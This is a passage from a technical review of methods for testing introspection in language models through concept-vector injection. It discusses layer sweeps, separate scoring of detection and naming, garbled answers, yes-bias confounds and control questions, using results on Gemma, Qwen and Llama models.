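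These intervals assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials on the same few concepts are not, because concepts differ widely in how easy they are to detect. At one layer and one strength, Gemma3-27B detected 55 of 500 concepts in at least 90% of trials and never detected 63. In the extreme case where a model always detects half of all concepts and never detects the rest, ten trials on each of five concepts would provide only five independent observations. The standard error would be 22 percentage points, instead of the 7 that the formula for 50 independent trials gives.

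Testing new concepts is therefore more useful than running extra trials on old ones. Hahami and colleagues collected 500 answers per setting in their sentence task but used only ten concepts overall, so it is less certain how well the result applies to other concepts. Testing the same concepts at every layer also helps, because otherwise a difference between two layers could arise from testing one of them with easier concepts.

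### Choosing the best cell

The highest rate in a grid of layers and strengths is partly due to luck, as with the weaker Claude models, and this can also make a real effect look sharper than it is. Suppose ten neighbouring cells (each one combination of layer and strength) all have a true introspection rate of 20%, and the researcher runs 50 trials in each. The highest observed rate among the ten will be about 29% on average, and any cell could have it. The researcher would therefore report a sharp peak of 29% at one layer, even though all ten cells have the same true rate.

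The remedy is to choose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and measure the rate on another. With 500 concepts, a researcher can pick the best combination on 250, report its rate on the other 250, and then swap the halves. If the best layers for the two halves are far apart, the location of the peak is uncertain, even if the peak is high. Running new trials on the same concepts would remove the effect of chance variation in individual answers, but the chosen combination might still happen to suit those particular words.

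Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 and strength 4 for Gemma3-27B because that combination gave the highest introspection rate, and they used it for most of their later experiments. With 500 concepts, chance probably had only a small effect. A more serious limit is that they chose the setting with one prompt and then compared seven prompts at that setting. A prompt that does badly there might do better at another layer. When they trained a vector to improve the model's reports, they did hold out concepts, training on 400 and testing on the other 100.

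### Relative depth and a checklist

Layer numbers are not directly comparable across models with different numbers of layers. Lederman and Mahowald swept layers 20 to 90 in both of their models. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126, so the sweep reached a relative depth of 96% in Qwen but only 71% in Llama. Layer 30 is at 32% in Qwen and 24% in Llama. A sweep can find a peak only within the range it covers. Macar and colleagues compared five models at relative depths from 30% to 70%, so they could not have found a peak like the one in Llama 3.1 8B, which lies in the first six of 32 layers.

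Relative depth also has a weakness, because it doesn't show how many layers remain after the injection. An injection at 67% depth leaves 20 layers in a 60-layer model and 10 in a 30-layer one. Researchers should give both the layer number and the relative depth, and say whether they count layers from zero.

For anyone running or judging a sweep:

- Name the extraction layer, the token or tokens used for recording, and any rescaling of the vector. If the extraction and injection layers always match, don't credit the peak to later processing alone.
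- Measure $\lVert v\rVert$ and $\lVert h\rVert$ at every layer, and give the relative disturbance beside $\alpha$.
- Publish the whole grid of layers and strengths, with the share of coherent answers in each cell.
- State where the injection starts and stops, and keep this fixed when comparing layers.
- Use many concepts, the same ones in every cell, and compute the intervals across concepts.
- Choose the best cell on some concepts and report its rate on others.
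- Cover the network from bottom to top, then test more closely spaced layers around the peak.
- Give each layer's number, its relative depth and the total number of layers.

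## Scoring detection and naming separately

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both claimed to notice an injected thought and named the right concept. A failure could therefore mean that the model noticed nothing, or that it noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, such as "apple" instead of "bread". Researchers who scored detection and naming separately found that the injection layer affects them differently. In some models, detection and naming peak at layers that are far apart.

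### Four rates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses four rates, which the researchers estimate from many trials:

- Detection rate, $P(\text{detect} \mid \text{injection})$: the share of injected trials in which the model says that it notices an injected thought, whatever it names.
- False positive rate, $P(\text{detect} \mid \text{no injection})$: the share of trials without injection in which the model claims to notice one.
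- Introspection rate, $P(\text{detect and name} \mid \text{injection})$: the share of injected trials in which the model claims detection and also names the right concept.
- Forced naming rate, $P(\text{name} \mid \text{started answer, injection})$: the share of injected trials in which the model names the right concept after the researcher has written the start of its answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about".

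A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has no assistant training, claimed to detect an injected concept in about 40% of injected trials and 42.3% of trials without injection, so its answers didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. The version trained as an assistant made no false claims, but that result depends on the prompt's wording. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and found that calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

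The false positive rate is measured without an injection, so a single value applies to every layer. The introspection rate can never exceed the detection rate, because it requires the model to claim a detection. The forced naming rate can exceed the detection rate. If the model always denies the injection at some layer, the introspection rate there is zero, even if the model could name the concept every time.

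The introspection rate is also a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{detect and name}) = P(\text{detect}) \times P(\text{name} \mid \text{detect})$$

All three terms refer to injected trials. If detection falls with depth while naming improves, the product can peak at a layer where neither of them does. Here is an invented case in the 60-layer model:

| Injection layer | Detection rate | Right name, when the model claims detection | Introspection rate |
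|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 30 | 45% | 30% | 13.5% |
| 40 | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| 50 | 10% | 80% | 8% |

This model's combined score peaks at two-thirds depth, although neither detection nor naming is best there. Lindsey's curve for Opus 4.1 also shows a combined score, so its peak could arise in the same way. His late-layer failures, where the model mentioned the concept without recognising an injection, would fit that explanation, but the combined score can't confirm it. *Introspection or entropy?* has the same ambiguity, because it tests 14 open models at seven relative depths and scores how often a model claims detection and then names the right concept.

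### Garbled answers

The detection rate and the introspection rate both depend on whether garbled answers count toward the total. Suppose that in 100 injected trials at a middle layer, a model gives 20 garbled answers, answers no 48 times and answers yes 32 times. In 12 of the 32 yes answers, it names the right concept. The detection rate is 32% of all trials, or 40% of the 80 coherent ones. The introspection rate is 12% of all trials, or 15% of the coherent ones.

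Now suppose that at a late layer 90 of 100 answers are garbled, six say no and four say yes:

| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 20 | 90 |
| Says no | 48 | 6 |
| Says yes | 32 | 4 |
| Detection rate, all trials | 32% | 4% |
| Detection rate, coherent trials | 40% | 40% |

Filtering for coherence raises the late layer's rate from 4% to 40%, so a plot of filtered rates would show no difference between the two layers. The late layer's filtered rate is also much less certain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 17% to 69%, compared with 30% to 51% for the middle layer.

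A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not make the ten coherent answers representative of all hundred trials. Some of them may have stayed coherent because the injected vector had little effect at that layer. If so, the filter would select the trials in which injection disturbed the model least, even though injection at that layer usually has the most disruptive effect.

Both rates are useful. The rate over all trials is the chance that an injection at this layer produces a report. The filtered rate is closer to how well the model can detect that something has happened when it can still answer. If the researcher publishes the share of coherent answers, a reader can convert between them, since the rate over all trials is the filtered rate multiplied by that share.

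Macar and colleagues count all trials. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers and instructed it to mark garbled ones as a no. Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku as the judge and excluded answers it found garbled, off topic or full of invented circumstances. They kept answers in which the model denies having any thoughts, so these denials lower their detection rate just as they lower Lindsey's success rate.

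The two groups also differ in which names they accept. Macar and colleagues accept the concept or something closely related. Lederman and Mahowald told their judge to be very lenient, so "weather" counts for lightning and "animal" for deer. Their instructions also mark as correct an example answer that mentions algorithms before identifying them as the injected thought. Lindsey would have failed that answer, as would Macar and colleagues. Since Lindsey saw this delayed recognition after injections at late layers, the looser rule probably raises scores most for those layers.

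### Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at different layers and plotted the rates separately. The detection rate peaks in the middle layers, while the forced naming rate keeps rising toward the late layers. The introspection rate is highest at layer 37 of 62, about 60% of the way through the model.

At that layer and strength 4, the average detection rate is 38.2%. When Gemma claims detection, it names the right concept 46.9% of the time for concepts it rarely detects and 66.1% for those it detects in at least 90% of trials. These figures imply an introspection rate between 18 and 25%. In a random sample of 100 of the concepts, the forced naming rate was 57.7%, well above the detection rate of 39.5%. So the information needed to name the concept is often available in trials where Gemma would have denied the injection.

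With the "mirrors" vector, Gemma never said it detected an injection, but one of its denials discussed "the inherent limitations of self-perception". With "silk", it denied the injection and the answer contained no trace of silk. A combined score treats these two failures alike.

Gemma's combined score peaked at a similar layer in a rather different experiment. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that process images as well as text. The researchers showed Gemma a plain grey image while they injected a concept, and asked it to report separately what it saw and what it thought. A trial counted as a success if Gemma claimed a detection and named the concept as a thought, not as something in the image. On 50 concepts, the success rate rose from zero at layer 21 to 16% by layer 29 and peaked at 38% at layer 37. Gemma made only three false claims in 972 trials without injection. Because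 this score also combines detection and naming, the agreement is little evidence of where detection alone would peak.

Macar and colleagues also calculated the correlation between detection and forced naming at each injection layer. The correlation was positive only when they injected concepts in the middle-to-late layers, where the concepts Gemma detected more often were also the ones it named more often.

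### Why naming is easy after a late injection

A little arithmetic makes clear why a model can easily name a concept injected late. At the end of the network, the model gives each word $t$ a score by comparing the residual stream with a vector $w_t$ that belongs to that word:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot h}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the factor by which the model rescales the stream first. If the researcher adds $\alpha v$ after the last layer, the lead of "bread" over "desk" gains an extra term:

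$$\frac{\alpha\,(w_{\text{bread}} - w_{\text{desk}}) \cdot v}{s}$$

With the invented values $w_{\text{bread}} \cdot v = 3$, $w_{\text{desk}} \cdot v = 0$, $\alpha = 4$ and $s = 2$, the extra term is 6 for "bread" and 0 for "desk". Because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, the odds of "bread" against "desk" rise by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400, without any layer processing the injection. The score for "yes" doesn't rise unless its vector points the same way as $v$, and there is no particular reason why it should.

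The calculation is almost the same for an injection a few layers from the top, because those layers change the stream only a little before it reaches the output mapping. The usual recording method probably adds to the effect, because by the late layers the stream at the last token before the answer is mostly preparation for the next word. A late vector may well point towards the word "bread" itself.

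This direct route is most likely to work in forced naming, because the researcher has already written the "yes" and the next word is the one the vector makes most likely. A high forced naming rate at a late layer therefore shows that the model can turn the vector into a word, which activation steering had already shown in ordinary text.

However, a concept vector's closeness to an output word poorly predicts detection. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each concept vector at layer 37 pointed towards the concept's own name, and found that this had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the detection rate. The correlation was 0.09 when they instead used each vector's strongest match with any word in the vocabulary. Rotating the vectors of undetected concepts towards the nearest output words did not improve detection.

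A fair test of naming needs a baseline that measures how injection alone affects the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* uses a prompt that doesn't ask about injected thoughts. Of the models that followed this prompt, only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than under the baseline. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, seemed to detect injections fairly well, reporting 61% of concept injections, 9% of random vectors and none of the trials without injection. But when asked about its thoughts, it gave the exact name in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under the baseline prompt.

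### Qwen and Llama with 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald ran the largest sweep that reports both detection and naming. Their layer labels, which range from 20 to 90, are layer numbers, not percentages of depth. The relative depths below are based on 94 layers for Qwen3-235B (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025) and 126 for Llama 3.1 405B (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026).

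Their rate of correct identification requires a claim of detection too, so it is an introspection rate. The rates in this table cover coherent answers only and average over strengths:

| Model | Rate | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Detection | 53.9% at layer 30 (32% depth) | 3.6% at layer 80 (85% depth) |
| Qwen3-235B | Introspection | 13.9% at layer 70 (74% depth) | 1.3% at layer 80 (85% depth) |
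| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection | 31.7% at layer 30 (24% depth) | 4.3% at layer 70 (56% depth) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Introspection | 12.9% at layer 30 (24% depth) | 0.7% at layer 80 (63% depth) |

Qwen's detection and introspection rates peak 40 layers apart. At layer 30, Qwen claims detection in more than half of its coherent answers, but at most about a quarter of those claims can include the right name, because the introspection rate does not exceed 13.9% at any layer. In Llama, both rates peak at the same early layer, where about 41% of detection claims include the right name.

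Neither introspection curve contradicts the rise of forced naming in Gemma. Qwen's curve falls to 1.3% at layer 80, but it could not have exceeded the detection rate there, which was 3.6%. Lederman and Mahowald did not begin Qwen's answer with "yes", so their curve can't show whether Qwen could have named the concept at that layer if they had.

Neither model made a false claim in control trials, but with only 30 of those trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false positive rates could be as high as 11% and 7%. The lowest detection rates in the table are below these limits, so they don't establish any detection at those layers. The height of Qwen's peak is also uncertain, because in a second experiment, with what looks like the same untreated condition, its detection rate reaches at most 36.6% between layers 20 and 80. For Llama, the two experiments agree. At many layers, Qwen answered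 yes about as often when the question concerned another model, so a yes is not always a report on its own state.

The filter may also have helped layer 70 rank first, since Qwen's coherence dips sharply between layers 65 and 75. For example, if only half of the answers at layer 70 were coherent, 13.9% of the coherent answers would be about 7% of all trials.

### Evidence that the two abilities are separate

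Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something unusual has happened without access to what it was. On their view, the model names the right concept only because the vector makes that word more likely. They support this with four experiments.

The first evidence comes from the wrong guesses in the sweep. Qwen reported a detection but named a specific wrong concept in 4,733 trials, and in 3,542 of these (74.8%) the wrong concept was "apple". The share exceeded 85% at layers 20 to 35 and the higher strengths, where detection is good. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses averaged 4.06 on a five-point concreteness scale, against 3.70 for the injected concepts.

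The model rarely named the concept correctly, even though the judge accepted near misses such as "toast" for bread. This is better evidence against partial access to the content than the unrelated words among its wrong guesses. Partial access should produce near misses, but the judge had already counted those as correct, so the wrong guesses could contain almost only unrelated words.

It's less clear why the models tend to guess "apple" when they name the wrong concept. Qwen could be giving its default example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "name a word". But Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% on the same request and still tends to guess it when wrong. Lederman and Mahowald also checked the injection prompt without an injection, and the probability of "apple" never rose above 0.014% at any layer. However, this check appears to cover the start of the answer,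 where the natural next word is "yes" or "no". Running the forced naming test without an injection would be a closer comparison.

In the second experiment, they changed the scripted reply in the prompt from "Ok" to the concept itself, such as "Bread." The model then sees the right word before the question, in a place where it makes no sense. Neither model made false claims as a result. In injected trials, the introspection rate rose more than the detection rate at every layer in both models:

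| | Largest rise in detection rate | Largest rise in introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.7% to 34.1% (layer 75) | 6.1% to 23.8% (layer 35) |
| Llama | 28.7% to 36.5% (layer 40) | 8.1% to 17.4% (layer 40) |

As expected, a model names a concept more often after the researcher has shown it the word. The introspection rate at a layer can therefore almost quadruple while the model becomes only somewhat better at detecting injections. On a combined score, this would have looked like a large gain in introspection. However, Qwen's detection also rose significantly at most layers, so the word in the prompt affected both detection and naming.

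In the third experiment, limiting the injection to the prompt in Qwen barely changed detection but made correct naming rarer after late injections. The change in detection was not statistically significant at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75. To measure naming, the researchers searched each answer for the injected word instead of relying on the lenient judge. The drop in correct naming was significant from layer 50 upwards, but not at layers 20 to 40. This pattern would be expected if naming after late injections relies on the injection directly influencing each word of the answer, while detection depends on processing the model finishes before it starts to write.

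The fourth experiment measured how far into the answer the wrong and right names appeared. For injections at layers 20 to 35 in Qwen, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. The right name appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. In a separate analysis of 2,915 coherent answers at layer 35, a judge read each answer word by word. The claim of detection usually came first, often at the first token, followed by the wrong names and then the right ones.

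Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model gives a default guess unless the continuing injection has had time to override it. Detection does come before naming, which fits this conclusion, but the question calls for a yes or no, so an answer that starts with "yes" will always put detection first. The timing of right and wrong names is stronger evidence, since both come after the claim of detection. The timing data cover only relative depths of 21 to 37% in Qwen, which excludes the layers where naming works best.

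Experiments on Gemma provide a different kind of support for scoring detection and naming separately. Macar and colleagues trained a vector to improve the model's reports. Adding it at layer 29 raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, but the forced naming rate by only 21.9. The vector improved detection when added at any of a broad range of layers, but improved forced naming only within a narrower band. Switching off certain components cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

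### Evidence for shared mechanisms

Detection and forced naming are positively correlated in Gemma's middle-to-late layers, which weakens the case for complete separation there. The components just mentioned also had a small effect on naming. Macar and colleagues describe the mechanisms as mostly separate, with possible overlap in certain layers.

Detection and naming can be correlated without sharing a mechanism. A vector that captures its concept unusually well might help the model detect the injection by one route and name the concept by another. The shared peak at layer 30 in Llama's detection and introspection curves could arise the same way. These curves must also resemble each other to some extent because the introspection rate has to be low wherever detection is low.

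Content-agnostic detection can still work better for some concepts than for others. Gemma detected garlic in every trial and silk in none. The concepts it detected best were mostly concrete and vivid, such as scorpions and thunderstorms. Qwen's ten best included "effect", "statement", "situation" and "reaction", and none of them was among Llama's ten best. So detection depends on both the injected vector and the model. A mechanism can respond to some directions more than others without passing on what they represent.

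Information about which concept was injected does at least reach a point where the model could use it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed their vector before asking the question, then measured how well the model's response identified which of nine concepts they had injected. Their measure was mutual information, the number of bits by which the response reduces uncertainty about the concept. It rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits when the prompt explained how a model might introspect. Perfect identification would be $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The vector can't have produced this result by pushing the answer directly towards the concept, because it was no longer active when the model answered.

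Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of an injection persist, but note that a stored trace could raise the probability of the right word without the model recognising anything. In their third experiment, with injection at layers 20 to 40, Qwen mentioned the concept about as often after the injection had stopped as during it. Something in the stored results therefore carried the content forward, but the experiment doesn't settle whether Qwen recognised it. The content-agnostic account fits Qwen's guesses of "apple" well, but it fits Gemma less well, since Gemma gives the right name in roughly half or more of the trials in which it claims detection.

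### Two best layers for Qwen3-235B

Macar and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B, to see whether their results on different prompts held in a larger model. They injected at layer 75, a relative depth of 80%. Lederman and Mahowald found that detection peaked at layer 30 and was only 22.7% at layer 75.

How garbled answers are scored can't explain this difference. Macar and colleagues count them as failures, which can only lower the rate at layer 75, where Qwen is less coherent. Layer 30's detection rate would fall below 22.7% of all trials only if fewer than 42% of its answers were coherent, and Lederman and Mahowald report high coherence in the early and middle layers except at the greatest injection strengths. Layer 30 would therefore almost certainly have the higher detection rate whether or not garbled answers count as failures.

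The choice of score explains much more. Macar and colleagues chose the layer in Gemma with the highest introspection rate. On that score, Qwen does best at layer 70 in Lederman and Mahowald's sweep, right next to layer 75. Switching scores on the same answers moves the best layer from a third of the way up the network to three-quarters. The filter matters here because it favours layer 70, but that layer would keep its lead over layer 35, which scores 6.1%, as long as more than about 44% of the answers at layer 70 were coherent.

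The detection rates still differ in size. Macar and colleagues report a higher rate for Qwen at layer 75 than for Gemma, which averaged 38.2% in their main experiment. Lederman and Mahowald's rate is much lower, at 22.7%, even though they exclude garbled answers. Injection strength may explain part of the gap, since Macar and colleagues used only strength 4, while the 22.7% is an average over strengths from 3.5 to 6. The two groups also used different concepts, judges and sampling settings. To separate these causes, someone would have to score the same set of Qwen answers by both methods, at each layer and at strength 4.

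## Checking that a yes is about the injection

If a model says yes after an injection and no without one, the vector caused the yes, but possibly in a way that has nothing to do with the question. A large added vector disturbs much of what the later layers compute, including whatever makes the model confident that the answer is no. If the same vector also pushes the model towards yes on "Is the Earth flat?", comparing detection rates across layers may only show where an injection most easily disturbs the model's answers.

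*Introspection or entropy?*, the study of 14 open models, builds on this worry to propose an alternative explanation for both the yes and the named concept. Its author published it on a discussion forum, without peer review. In this explanation, the injection first weakens a confident "no", so the model sometimes says yes. The model then has to name a concept to complete the sentence, and the vector, which is still active, makes the injected concept the most likely word. The author calls this second step concept leakage. Together, the two steps could lead a model to say "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread" even if nothing in it had registered the injection.

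Lederman and Mahowald already explain naming in roughly this way. The dispute is therefore mostly about the yes.

### How answer rates can hide a shift

A model chooses between "yes" and "no" by comparing their scores, which researchers call logits. What matters is the difference between them:

$$d = \text{score}_{\text{yes}} - \text{score}_{\text{no}}, \qquad P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

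The formula for the probability ignores all other words. Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 4 on two questions, one with a near-certain "no" and one with a borderline "no":

| | d before | P(yes) before | d after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain no | −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.25% |
| Borderline no | −2 | 12% | +2 | 88% |

An injection could push a model toward "yes" by the same amount on two questions, "Is the Earth flat?" and one about injected thoughts, but change only the second answer to "yes". Someone who counts answers would conclude that the injection affected only the second question, and the model would appear to have detected it.

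A false positive rate of zero doesn't resolve this objection, because the rival account also predicts that the model answers "no" without an injection. The base version of Gemma3-27B fits that account rather well, since it had no confident "no" for an injection to weaken and answered "yes" about equally often with and without one.

But weakening alone can't explain the highest detection rates. Shrinking $d$ towards zero never raises the probability of "yes" above 50%, and the assistant version of Gemma detected some concepts in at least 90% of trials. The rival account also needs the assumption that $d$ ends up above zero for some vectors and below zero for others. If so, we might expect the vectors that work best on the detection question to produce yes answers to other questions too.

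### Unrelated questions

Lindsey injected his vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no and found no rise in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who first released their study as *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, repeated this control with 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole and whether the model gets tired. For each model, they injected the ten concepts it detected best at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 750 trials per question.

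Without an injection, Qwen3-235B answered no to 18 of the questions and Llama 3.1 405B answered no to 19. With injections, Qwen's yes rate stayed below 3% on 17 of those 18 questions, and Llama's stayed below 1% on 18 of its 19. These rates are averages over layers, but they leave little room for a high rate at any one layer. Each layer had 50 trials, and a rate of 0.1% is a single yes in 750 trials.

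The exception in Llama was the question of whether snakes have eyelids, which it answered yes 11.2% of the time. In Qwen it was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which got about 170 yes answers (22.7%), enough to account for every trial at more than three layers. Qwen's usual wrong guess about an injected thought is "apple", so these answers seem to reflect a bias towards fruit more than a bias towards saying yes.

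Without an injection, Qwen said yes when asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it remembers earlier conversations. Under injection, it said yes only 51.5% and 54.0% of the time, respectively. Llama also normally said yes to the diamond question, but did so only 30.1% of the time under injection. A general push towards yes would not lower these rates, but a disturbance that weakens any confident answer would. However, Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so the models may already have been nearly undecided.

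The logit lens was used to look for shifts too small to change the answer. This method applies the model's output mapping to a middle layer to see which words that layer already favours. On the unrelated control questions, injection mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level, though for some injection layers the ratio rose modestly in layers nearer the output. When the model was asked about an injected thought and denied it, the ratio rose strongly. Reported increases range from tenfold to a trillionfold, so the size of the effect is unclear, but its direction differs from most of the control results.

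### Questions that resemble the injection prompt

A question about penguins differs from the detection question in topic, format and plausibility, so Lederman and Mahowald also wrote controls that are much closer to the detection question.

In the most absurd test, they told Qwen that Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and asked whether he was doing so. Qwen always said no when nothing was injected into Qwen itself, but when a concept was injected, its yes rate peaked at 16.3% at layer 30 and declined at later layers. In another set of tests, they claimed that they could let Qwen see images, feel its hands, touch things or see the user's face. They ran these tests with all 821 concepts at layers 20 to 30. At layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel its hands in 29% of trials.

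Qwen's detection rate also peaks at layer 30, so some of that peak must come from a readiness to accept strange claims in this format. Detection rates were higher, at 30 to 60%, and Lederman and Mahowald suggest that Qwen has some genuine access to its state, since it more readily affirms something a researcher can really do. However, the difference in plausibility also supports the rival account. If Qwen is less sure of its "no" on the more plausible question, the same disturbance will change it to a "yes" more often.

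The third-person control uses a longer, single-message prompt with a question about another model's thoughts. Qwen reads a transcript of the injection experiment with "another AI model", which has replied only "Ok", and judges whether the researcher injected a thought into that model. The other model is fictional and the vector goes into Qwen, so Qwen has no evidence for a yes. Without an injection, neither Qwen nor Llama ever answered yes.

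With an injection, Qwen's third-person yes rate rose steeply at layers 65 to 75 (69 to 80% depth), and at the highest strengths it exceeded the first-person rate. The first-person rate had its largest lead at layers 25 to 35. At layer 30 and strength 5, for example, it was 46 percentage points higher. Llama's lead was smaller, at most about 15 points, at layer 40.

Qwen most often names the right concept late in the network, at layer 70, but that is also where it most often reports an injection in a model that doesn't exist. In Llama, both rates peak at layer 30. A correct report at these layers is therefore weak evidence that the model detected anything about itself.

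Lederman and Mahowald originally read the early-layer lead as evidence of direct access to internal states. The alternative they considered was probability matching, in which a bread vector makes text about bread more probable and the actual prompt less probable, and the model infers from this mismatch that someone has injected a thought. That inference should work equally well on another model's transcript, so they took any extra first-person detection to be direct.

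They have since lost confidence in this argument, because the difference in prompt length could also explain the first-person lead. When they wrote long first-person prompts by changing "another AI model" to "yourself", Qwen's yes rate at early layers fell to about the third-person level, even when the final question asked about Qwen's "current internals". They also tried a short third-person prompt, which asks Qwen about thoughts injected into a second speaker called Chat. With this prompt, the third-person rate rose a great deal but often remained significantly below the first-person rate.

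So part of the early lead came from prompt length. Qwen's high detection rate at layer 30 depends on a short prompt, and a sweep with a single prompt can't show this dependence.

### Comparing logits across questions

*Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025) argued for comparing logits soon after Lindsey's first results. Godet injected an all-caps vector into Mistral 22B, a small open model, at the last token of a short prompt. He asked either whether the model detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3, and found that $d$ followed the same pattern across layers and strengths for both questions. At a strength of about 6, Mistral said yes to the injected thought and no to the sum, so counting answers would have suggested introspection. He saw the same effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

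His test mainly used one vector and a prompt that didn't explain the experiment. A commenter who repeated it in Gemma 2 models, with vectors made by Lindsey's method, got mixed results. In the 27B model, the "logic" vector raised $d$ at certain layers on the detection question only. In other cases, $d$ moved together on the two questions.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports a similar check in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Hahami and colleagues had also found a yes-or-no confound. Across three early layers and four strengths, $d$ on the detection question correlated at 0.999 with $d$ on the question of whether 1+1=3. The paper treats yes-bias as ruled out because the average $d$ on the sum was close to zero. But a $d$ of zero means that Llama gave "yes" and "no" equal probability when asked whether 1+1=3. Both this and the correlation are what one would expect if the injection affected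 the two answers in the same way.

The forum study applies the comparison to 14 models, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. Its score is the difference between two shifts:

$$\text{score} = \Delta d_{\text{detection}} - \Delta d_{\text{factual}}$$

Each $\Delta d$ is the change the injection causes on one type of question. A positive score means the injection moves the model's answer further towards yes on the detection question than on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?".

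The mean score was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. The author interprets this as largely deflationary, but individual models showed large effects in both directions. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The interval is too narrow to reflect the variation between models, since these four scores alone would give an interval of roughly ±1 across 14 models. A different selection of models could easily have produced a clearly positive or negative mean.

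The detection and factual shifts often rise and fall at the same depths, even when one is consistently larger. In models where this happens, a peak in a layer sweep's detection curve partly marks the depth where injection most disturbs yes-or-no answers. The link was weaker in four models, including Qwen3-235B, so the result may not apply to Lederman and Mahowald's curves.

The author also found that the more confident the model initially was in answering no (a strongly negative $d$), the further its answer moved towards yes. This pattern supports the rival account, but it creates a problem for the score. If injection halved every $d$, a detection question starting at −4 would move up by 2, and "Is the Earth flat?", starting at −12, would move up by 6. The score would be 2 − 6 = −4, even though injection had the same proportional effect on both questions. A real detection effect of 3 would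 still leave the score negative, at −1. A fair comparison needs control questions on which the model starts out as confident as it is on the detection questions.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closer to this by using control questions with normal yes rates near 0%, 50% and 100%. The shifts on these questions were smaller than on the detection question. Their result with the explanatory document is also hard to attribute to a weakened "no". In *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, the injection raised $d$ by 4.4 when the prompt contained the document. Without the document, the yes rates of 0.2% and 0.3% imply a rise of about 0.4. The probability of "no" was very high before the injection in both cases, so it can't explain a difference of that size. Prompt length can't explain it either, since meaningless text of the same length produced a much smaller shift.

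In a comment under the forum study, one of these researchers objected that its author left the injection on while the model answered, which adds noise to the answer and lets the vector supply the concept's name directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switch the injection off before they ask the question, so an active vector can't leak the concept into the answer. The noise objection is less certain, because Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen's detection rate barely changed when they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, although their injection still covered the question.

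### Mismatched and inverted questions

The forum study includes a mismatch test, in which the prompt names a particular concept. For example, it might say that the researcher may have injected a thought about oceans and ask whether the model detected one. The author injected either the "oceans" vector or the vector of a very different concept, such as "masquerades", and compared the shifts in $d$. If a model can tell what the injected thought is about, the matching vector should move it further towards yes. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models.

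The models' equal response to both vectors is evidence against access to the concept, at least on average over the seven depths. It leaves open whether the models detect that an injection took place. A model that detects an injection without knowing its content, as Lederman and Mahowald propose, would also respond equally to both vectors. The author's conclusion that the models fail Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation therefore goes further than the data.

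The inversion test is better suited to the yes itself. The author reversed the questions so that the normal answer is yes, and asked "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" or "Is the Earth round?". The possible explanations predict different movements under injection:

| Question | Normal answer | General push towards yes | Weakening of any confident answer | Detection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
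| Did you detect an injected thought? | No | Towards yes | Towards yes | Towards yes |
| Is the Earth flat? | No | Towards yes | Towards yes | No change |
| Was this a control trial? | Yes | Towards yes | Towards no | Towards no |
| Is the Earth round? | Yes | Towards yes | Towards no | No change |

Qwen3-235B shifted towards answering no on both inverted questions. The shift on the first question alone would have looked like introspection, but the shift on the second suggests a general weakening. Gemma3-27B also shifted strongly towards no on the factual questions. Other models fit none of the columns. Qwen-14B shifted towards no on the factual questions, but towards saying that the injected trial was a control trial, which is the reverse of detection. The author suspects that the wording about control trials confused models.

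The pattern was clearer when the author plotted individual questions instead of model averages. Large positive and negative values of $d$ both shrank towards zero. This is good evidence that injection weakens confident answers in many open models. Other factors may also contribute to a yes about an injected thought, and the author says the results don't rule out introspection in these models.

### Causal bypassing

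A more general objection applies to any experiment that changes a model's internal state and then checks its self-report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention may produce an accurate report without the state causing the report. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it to call itself risk-seeking, without the model drawing on its actual tendencies.

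They argue that the detection question answers this objection best, because a vector for all caps, for example, has nothing to do with the idea of an injection. They consider naming the concept much weaker evidence.

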